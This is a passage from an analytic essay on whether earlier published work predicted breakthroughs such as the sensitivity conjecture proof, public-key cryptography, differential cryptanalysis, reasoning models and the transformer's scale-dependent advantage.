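Many specialists suspected that the sensitivity conjecture was true, but they did not expect such a short, simple proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages* (2019), Claire Mathieu said her first reaction to the paper was "uh-oh", because a proof that comes after 30 years is usually very long or very deep. Aaronson says in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that the basic ingredients were all available in the early 1990s.

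Huang wrote in the comments on Aaronson's post that he heard of the problem in 2012, began to think about this kind of matrix calculation in 2013, and returned to it whenever he learned a new tool. In June 2019 he was in a Madrid hotel writing a grant proposal about the approach when he saw that he could change the signs. The public record had barely changed in that time. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, a 2010 survey by Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, had already listed the cube question as equivalent to the conjecture, and its readers had little more reason to expect a proof in 2018 than in 2011.

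### How long the warnings lasted

| What somebody proved | What was already on record | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set bound, May 2016 | The polynomial argument for four options, May 2016 | Ten days |
| Fast primality test, 2002 | Agrawal and Biswas's random test, about 1999 | About 3 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1994 | Ribet's theorem, 1986 | 8 years |
| Bounded prime gaps, 2013 | The reduction to a level above ½, 2005 | 8 years |
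| Poincaré conjecture, 2003 | Ricci flow, 1982 | 21 years |
| Sensitivity conjecture, 2019 | The reduction to cubes, 1992 | 27 years |

In each of these cases, the earlier work pointed to a route that someone later followed, but it was no help in predicting when the proof would come. Even the short waits in the first two rows differ by a factor of about 100.

The two shortest waits followed a new technique that had already worked on a closely related problem, while the longest followed a restatement of the problem that came with no new way to attack it. That difference is worth looking for, but six successes are too few to establish a rule, and the proof took another two decades even after Hamilton had a powerful new technique.

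The earlier work was also a poor guide to who would finish the proof. Kayal and Saxena had only just finished their bachelor's degrees, and neither Zhang nor Perelman was an obvious candidate. It would have been more useful to ask how many people could now finish it. When a technique was public and nearly sufficient, more than one person did. Ellenberg and Gijswijt found the same argument within days of each other, as Maynard and Tao did with theirs.

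### Reductions that went nowhere, or took fifty years

A problem can be reduced to a conjecture that turns out to be false. In 2005 Henry Cohn and three colleagues conjectured that certain combinatorial structures exist. If they did, computers could multiply two n × n tables of numbers in slightly more than n² steps, which is close to the minimum because each table has n² entries. Croot and colleagues report that the cap set method, 11 years after the conjecture, ruled out an algorithm of this type. Until then, the problem would have looked to an outsider much like Fermat's Last Theorem after Ribet's work, with one conjecture left to prove.

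Some unproved assumptions remain open after they are no longer needed. The random primality test looks for a witness, a number that exposes n as composite. Granville explains that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite n has a witness no larger than 2(log₂ n)². For a 100-digit number, that means trying about 220,000 candidates, so the test doesn't need randomness. This reduction dates from the 1970s. Agrawal's group found a way around the hypothesis in 2002, but it remained unproved until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the checks of that proof.

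That proof also shows that an old research programme can still produce results after it seems to have stalled. Its human co-author, Levent Alpöge, calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A list of stalled approaches made in October 2026 could reasonably have included Stepanov's.

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In the 1970s Leonard Berman and Hartmanis, who would later be right about primality, conjectured that the hardest of these problems are all essentially the same. Bornemann notes that a proof would show that the answer to P versus NP is no, and that Agrawal had proved a weak form of the conjecture about two years before the primality test. An observer in 2002 could therefore see a possible route to settling P versus NP, an encouraging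 partial result and a mathematician who had just solved a famous problem. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems, so the conjecture remained unproved after nearly fifty years.

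## Discoveries their makers kept secret

Andrew Wiles worked in secret, but he started from a published theorem. Organizations have sometimes kept an entire discovery secret. In two cases from cryptography, the dates of the secret discoveries have since become public, so we can measure how long outsiders took to make the same discoveries. In a recent case from AI, a company announced what it had achieved but kept its method secret.

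### How public-key cryptography works

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key secret to decode it.

The best-known method is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. With numbers far too small to be safe, it works like this:

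1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get N = 33.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20. She then picks two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20. Here 3 and 7 will do, since 3 × 7 = 21.
3. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
4. To send her the number 5, someone works out 5³ = 125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26.
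5. She works out 26⁷, which is about 8 billion, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5.

An eavesdropper who knows 33, 3 and 26 still needs the 7. The obvious way to find it is to split 33 into its primes, which is easy for 33 but impractical when the primes are long enough.

### Found at GCHQ, then found again

In the 1960s James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, while the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of secret keys. Ellis recalls in his 1987 paper, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, that it was "obvious to everyone, including me" that secure communication needed a shared secret.

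A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, since the receiver would know what noise had been added. Anyone else listening would hear only noise. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could also work if the recipient took part in it. One night in bed, he proved in a few minutes that it could, at least in principle. His report of January 1970 used impossibly large look-up tables, and he left the search for a practical version to people who knew more number theory.

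Clifford Cocks found one, which he described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). His method is RSA, except that the sender always raises the message to the power N. In the example above, 5³³ also leaves a remainder of 26. Cocks estimated that the work of encoding grows roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in N, while an interceptor's work grows roughly as the fourth root of N. For a 200-digit N, the sender needs at most about 8 million steps, while an interceptor needs about 10^50.

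Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender locks the message, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second.

He later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11, which is 5. The first person works out 5³ and the second 8⁴, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 11, so they share 4 as a key without either of them having sent it.

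Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. *Non-secret encryption* credits Ralph Merkle with the same idea. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the agency's work.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
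| A method that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simple key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

The last lag is uncertain because, according to Ellis, Williamson wrote up his idea long after he had it.

GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while researchers working in the open took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA. One comparison proves little, but it fits Yin and Wang's finding that programmers set records faster when they could see one another's entries. The public researchers also thought of digital signatures, which GCHQ had not, according to Schneier (1998) in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

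GCHQ began releasing its papers in December 1997, nearly 28 years after Ellis's report and a few days after his death. Diffie accepted the agency's claim, as Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers*.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Around 1974 IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the result through look-up tables called S-boxes.

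Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such ciphers. The attacker obtains the coded versions of two messages that differ in a known way. Mixing in the key flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1, so it flips the same bits in both messages. With the key 0111, for instance, 1100 becomes 1011 and 1010 becomes 1101. The messages differ in their middle two bits both before and after, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

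The S-boxes then change the difference unevenly. In an example from Coppersmith (1994), *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, 8 of 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, an attacker can use such biases to find the key.

Coppersmith was on the IBM team, which knew about this attack by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team designed the S-boxes to resist it, partly by allowing a bias of at most 8 in 32. As a result, an attacker needs about 160 trillion messages of his own choosing to break DES this way.

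IBM published the S-boxes but not the reasoning behind them. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, the company decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack and weaken the country's lead in cryptography.

Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis appeared publicly in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) also presented the method, and showed that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 of the standard's 16 rounds faster than trying every key. Outside researchers therefore took 14 to 16 years to replicate IBM's discovery, and IBM took 20 years to confirm it.

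IBM was hiding the reason for a strength, but many outsiders who noticed the secrecy wrongly suspected a deliberate weakness.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct answer.

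Most of the precursors were public, and Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* describes them. In 2021 OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem and a second model, called a verifier, pick the best. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that models do better when prompted to reason one step at a time, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting.

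STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published two months later, used such reasoning for training. The model writes out solutions, the researchers train it on the ones that reach the right answer, and they repeat the process.

In May 2023 OpenAI published work on process supervision, which scores every step of a solution rather than only its final answer. The company hired people to judge 800,000 steps. The same month, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published Tree of Thoughts, which lets a model explore several lines of reasoning and back out of bad ones.

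OpenAI also hired Noam Brown, who had built an AI that beat the best humans at poker. In June 2023 he announced that he would try to generalize the search methods used in such games, even if answers became 1,000 times slower and more costly. He suggested that this might be worth it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, the press reported an internal breakthrough called Q*. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a model that used vast computing resources to solve maths problems at grade-school level, though Reuters could not verify this.

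Outsiders guessed the general approach within days. In *The Q\* hypothesis*, Lambert (2023) proposed that OpenAI was generating trees of reasoning, scoring each step and training on the results with reinforcement learning. He thought this was "much smaller of a leap than people believe". Understanding AI also expected a mix of language models, search and reinforcement learning, and doubted that it was the crucial breakthrough toward human-level AI.

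OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time, but it did not give the details of the method. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

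Outsiders therefore had to guess how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer* considers four hypotheses. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* suggests that the model wrote several candidates for each step and rated them. It also predicts that an open copy would be harder to build than a copy of ChatGPT had been.

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a technical paper on how it had built the model, according to the online history Neuron Makers. DeepSeek had mostly rewarded correct final answers, which simple rules could check. The paper listed step-by-step scoring and tree search, two popular guesses about how OpenAI had built its o1 model, among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. This shows that a lab could get results similar to o1's without either technique, though it doesn't show how o1 itself worked.

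| Date | What became public | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting and STaR | Models gain from writing out steps and can learn from their own correct solutions |
| Mid-2023 | Process supervision, Tree of Thoughts and Brown's plans | OpenAI is trying to trade more computing per answer for better reasoning |
| November 2023 | Press reports about Q* | Something has probably worked on easy maths, but its importance is unclear |
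| September 2024 | o1 | Reinforcement learning produces large gains, by a method still unknown |
| January 2025 | R1 | One complete recipe |

Press reports gave almost ten months' warning of o1. Process supervision came 16 months before o1, but that signal is easy to overrate in hindsight. Lambert and Understanding AI picked out the right papers after they knew from the leak to look for a maths breakthrough at OpenAI. In the summer of 2023, readers had many other papers to consider besides those.

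R1 followed o1 by 130 days. If OpenAI's discovery dates from the time of the Q* reports, the replication lag was about 14 months. Both lags are much shorter than most of those in cryptography, but DeepSeek had an advantage over Diffie and Hellman because it knew that what it was attempting could be done.

### How large the gain was

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better training method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated this gain for reasoning models by fitting a curve relating benchmark scores to training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times the compute it actually used to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions, a gain of about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates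 run from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, for several reasons:

- Reasoning models also spend more compute on each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, and roughly half of the gain came from this longer thinking, not from training.
- Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.
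- Other improvements arrived at the same time, which may have made the gain look smaller than it was.
- The benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals two and a half years of progress, and a hundredfold gain equals five. Even the top of Epoch AI's range is therefore well short of a ten-year discontinuity, although language models may improve at a different pace.

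The change of pace afterwards may matter more. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. It notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But o1 came out five months after the speedup began, so it can't be the whole explanation unless the April date is imprecise.

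### From agencies to companies

In the 1970s government agencies either made these discoveries themselves or, as with DES, helped decide whether a company should publish what it had found. No public evidence suggests that any government had reasoning models before OpenAI did. Governments will probably have to learn about the next such method from a company.

Ellis writes that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible, so GCHQ had no reason to reveal even that its methods existed. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted customers, and to sell o1 it had to show everyone that it worked. A company that used its best methods only for its own research would not have to reveal that they existed.

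### What the companies still publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute and how people use their models.

The researchers had changed many of the questions and the list of companies, which partly explains the fall. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. The index is only indirect evidence about breakthroughs, because just three of its 100 questions concern training methods.

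There is more direct evidence that companies hold back methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every leading company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute, and once in a while finds one that multiplies its effective compute by about 10. If he is right, discoveries as large as reasoning models happen occasionally, and the public may not hear about all of them.

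Evidence from 2026 also shows AI companies delaying or withholding information. OpenAI released its loss figures nine months after the trend changed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative in a November assessment of Anthropic's research.

But some developers still publish a great deal. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists published training techniques, including a four-stage recipe for reasoning models and a method called Muon, which it credits with roughly doubling the value of compute. Outsiders can learn what is possible from such papers, but not whether a more secretive company made the same discovery a year earlier.

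### What secrecy hid

Secrecy seems to hide the date and details of a discovery more than its direction. By the end of 2023, for example, outsiders were roughly right about the direction of reasoning models, but they could not tell when a product would appear, how good it would be or which of several methods would work.

Public-key cryptography fits only in a weaker sense. Outsiders found the same methods despite the secrecy, so the direction was open to them. But an observer in 1975 could have seen only the problem of delivering keys, and most experts would have said it had no solution. Differential cryptanalysis fits even less well, because the visible secrecy led people to look for a flaw that did not exist.

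The difference is probably due to what the secret-keepers had published before. OpenAI's researchers had been describing their work until months before the leak. Hunter Lightman had given a public OpenAI talk on process supervision in July 2023, and Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* confirms that he and Brown worked on o1. GCHQ's mathematicians had left no such public record. If AI companies keep publishing less, the direction of their work will also become harder to see.

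These cases may also understate how well secrecy works, because we know only about secrets that came out. If GCHQ had kept its papers closed, historians would credit Diffie and Hellman with the first discovery and record no lag.

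## The transformer, whose advantage grew with scale

Google researchers published the transformer's design in June 2017 and released their code, so anyone could try to copy it. But neither the paper nor the code showed that the transformer's advantage over older networks would keep growing with more compute. To find that out, someone had to train both kinds of network at several sizes and compare them.

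### How attention works

A language network represents each word as a list of numbers. Before 2017 the leading translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). By the hundredth word, the information kept from the first has been through 99 updates. The computer also can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, which makes poor use of graphics chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

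Attention lets a word take in information from any other word directly. The network calculates three more lists of numbers for each word: a query, which represents the kind of information that would help interpret the word; a key, which represents the kind it can supply; and a value, which is the information it passes on. Training determines how the network calculates these lists.

In the text "river bank flooded", "bank" could mean the side of a river or a business that lends money. Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 0, 2):

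| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 67% | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24% | (5, 5) |
| flooded | (1, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9% | (10, 0) |

1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up the results. For "river" this gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the length of a key. Here d is 4, so divide by 2.
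3. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, and divide by the total to get weights that add up to 100%. This is the softmax function. It turns 2, 1 and 0 into 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which are 67%, 24% and 9% of their total.
4. Add up the values in those proportions, which gives (8.8, 1.2).

If the first number in a value stands for water and the second for money, "bank" started out evenly split and is now mostly about water. (The numbers in a real network rarely have such clear meanings.)

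For a whole text, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. QKᵀ holds all nine scores for the three words. No score depends on another, so a chip can calculate them all together.

The transformer divides scores by √d because longer keys produce larger scores. Without this division, "river" would get 87% of the weight in this example. With keys of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 design, one word could easily get nearly all the weight, and training would then hardly change the scores.

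Attention computes a score for every pair of words, so the number of steps grows with the square of the text's length. For a 50-word sentence, with 512 numbers representing each word, an attention layer takes about a tenth as many steps as a recurrent layer. Beyond 512 words, it takes more steps than a recurrent layer, but the chip can do them in parallel.

### Old parts in a new combination

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer mostly from published parts, which they credit in *Attention Is All You Need*. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system so it could look back over the original sentence while producing the translation. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, found that attention added 2.8 points to their system's BLEU score, which rates out of 100 how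 closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

In 2016 Cheng, Dong and Lapata used attention within a single text, again alongside a recurrent network. The same year Parikh and three colleagues used attention without recurrence for an easier task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrence with attention in translation too, and this proposal began the transformer project.

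Two other borrowed parts made it practical to stack many layers. Residual connections, which He and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2015, add each layer's input to its output, so a layer only has to learn a correction. Layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed in 2016, keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range.

Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √d and ran attention eight times in parallel, each time with different queries, keys and values. Running attention only once lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points. Because attention doesn't account for word order, they also added a pattern of waves that marks each word's position.

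Several other teams were trying to get rid of recurrence at the time. A month earlier, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) had presented ConvS2S, a translation system that combines neighbouring words layer by layer. An observer in early 2017 could therefore have seen strong demand for networks that work in parallel, much as one in the early 1960s could have seen the demand for faster Fourier transforms. Predicting that attention would do better than ConvS2S's approach would have been harder.

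Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with the best earlier systems:

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
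| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German, the small transformer beat the combined ConvS2S models with about a twenty-third of their compute. On French, it lost to every earlier system in the table, and only the large one came out ahead. (The paper gives 41.0 for this score in one place, which would put the large transformer just behind the combined models.)

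The result was a small discontinuity. The best German score had risen from 23.0 in August 2015 to 26.4 in May 2017, or about 1.9 points a year. The large transformer added another 2 points a month later, which put it about one year ahead of trend, although a trend based on two earlier scores is very rough.

One reviewer for NeurIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the transformer paper, called the work "already the talk of the community" in a review the conference has published, and said that many people were trying to replicate it. The same reviewer thought that none of the techniques was strikingly new, but that getting the combination to work was a major achievement. The three reviewers were judging a translation system, and none asked whether its advantage would grow with more compute. OpenAI's first GPT model, in June 2018, and Google's BERT, in October 2018, showed that a single transformer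 trained on a large body of text could be adapted to many language tasks.

### A gain that depends on compute

Researchers usually give a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, as if a better method saved the same proportion of compute on every model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. One set of transformers had modern refinements, and another had four of these undone to approximate the 2017 design.

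They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each type of network reached with a given amount of compute, C:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, which sets a floor on any model's loss. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute rises.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer close to the 2017 design | 74.9 | 0.089 |
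| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly lower. Let f(C) be the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to that of the 2017-style transformer gives

f(C) = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ (C ÷ 3 × 10^12)^0.33

so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. This is a scale-dependent gain. If the two curves had the same exponent, f(C) would be a constant. At about 3 × 10^12 FLOPs, less than the smallest models in the study used, the curves cross and the advantage disappears.

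Gundlach and colleagues report the advantage at four points:

| Point of comparison | Times more compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| A weak performance threshold (a loss of 5.3) | 7.9 |
| A stronger threshold | 29 |
| Compute of leading models in 2017 | About 77 |
| Compute of leading models in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs) | 352 |

The factor of 352 applies if developers split their compute between larger models and more data as Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020. DeepMind published a better split in 2022 and tested it on a model called Chinchilla. That split multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at 2023 compute, and improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total,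 the better split for about 16% and everything else for about 12%.

On this account, the transformer, introduced in 2017, produced most of the measured progress in pretraining methods over a decade, but the benefit arrived gradually as developers bought more computers. Someone watching efficiency improve steadily could easily have thought that new ideas kept arriving.

Developers with little compute benefited much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOPs, better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain over about ten years, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware.

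### Why small tests can mislead

The transformer's advantage grew with scale, like that of the clerk's sorting method, which saves almost no work on ten names and a great deal on a million. People can work out on paper how much work the sorting method will save on a longer list, but no one has a comparable proof for neural networks, so researchers have to measure how performance changes with scale.

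On small models, the way researchers set up a network can matter as much as its design. Gundlach and colleagues first trained their LSTMs with dropout, a standard safeguard that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout cut the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute, about as much as the transformer's whole advantage at the weak threshold. A researcher who compared the two designs only once, at a small size, could have blamed the LSTM's design for the effects of a bad configuration, or overlooked a better design.

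More compute makes this kind of gain easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a 2026 in which nobody has discovered the transformer. A well-built transformer might then be 1,000 times better than an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times better, which nobody could miss. If so, rapid growth in compute is a reason to expect discoveries of this kind, although it doesn't show what they will be.

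Small tests also produce false positives. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped small models but eventually harmed large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an improvement usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did. Gains from different improvements also overlap. Four refinements separate the modern transformer from the 2017-style one. Tests that removed them one at a time implied a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but removing all four at once showed a factor of 1.33.

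### How firm the numbers are

The large figures depend on extending curves from very small models. The first version of the study, in November 2025, estimated the advantage at 2023 compute to be a factor of 725. The revised version, which includes larger LSTMs, puts it at 352. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds the results persuasive but notes that the study draws conclusions about 10^23 FLOPs from LSTMs trained with at most 10^17, which he calls "heroically extrapolating".

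The estimate is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs to its measured value. Making the gap 25% smaller reduced the total gain from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger raised the gain to 35,860. In both cases, the transformer and the better split of compute still made up most of the total, so their importance is much better established than the size of the gain.

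The study has some independent support: Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on recorded speech. But it may understate how common scale-dependent gains are. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought points to two studies in which that gain grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs in one and 20 at 10^20 FLOPs in the other. Because these estimates differ so much, they are better evidence that the gain grows than of how large it is.

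Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on the quality of training data. They took a factor of three for it from other research.

### Estimates from the historical record

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which better methods multiply the value of a developer's parameters and data by a constant factor each year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be 22,000-fold, though they never observed a gain that large in their data.

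Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer itself contributed a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace they found. At that pace, the 77-fold gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues would equal more than four years. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale, which leaves little room for its advantage to grow. By either estimate, the transformer falls short of a ten-year discontinuity.

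Their formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that this could distort the result if developers with better methods use less data because they can lead without it. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the formula would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments give data an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first estimate, this gap would make their yearly rate of progress about nine times too high.

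If the correction applied to all of their estimate, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold. But Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the developers with the best methods also have the most data. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%.

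Ho calls this criticism of his own work "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Epoch AI still gives a central estimate of threefold progress a year for the 2024 study, but with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. I would therefore use the historical record as evidence that methods improved quickly, but not to estimate how much any one method contributed.

### How much came from better data

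Neither approach cleanly separates better algorithms from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that data had contributed most, and that developers in 2022–2024 had mostly just made their models and datasets bigger. He saw signs that algorithms were starting to matter more, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published recipes for building and training models, from 2019 to 2025, with public datasets from the same years. They trained models using up to 10^19 FLOPs and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both at once gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

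This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than the title implies. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest design change. Both studies found that the refinements made after the transformer contributed little at small scale.

Patel and Han also doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its data carefully, while a large one can learn from much more mixed material. Many changes to the recipes also served mainly to keep long training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. Better data may therefore matter less, and better designs more, at the scale where leading companies work. Nobody has published the same experiment at that scale.

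### What a lab could have measured in 2017

A laboratory could have estimated in 2017 how fast the transformer's advantage would grow by training transformers and LSTMs at perhaps eight sizes each, on the same data, and comparing the slopes of the two loss curves. Vaswani and colleagues varied the transformer's size and found that bigger models were better, but they did not train recurrent networks across the same range of sizes.

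Google could easily have afforded this slope test in 2017, and so could many universities, which had access to the same public code. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Vaswani and colleagues spent 672 chip-hours training one large transformer on the slower P100. On 2017 hardware, the test would therefore have cost about as much as training a few large transformers, plus the preliminary runs needed to find good settings.

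With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found, the test would have predicted that a thousandfold increase in compute would increase the transformer's advantage about tenfold. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the predicted increase would range from about 5 to 17 times. That range is precise enough to justify building larger transformers.

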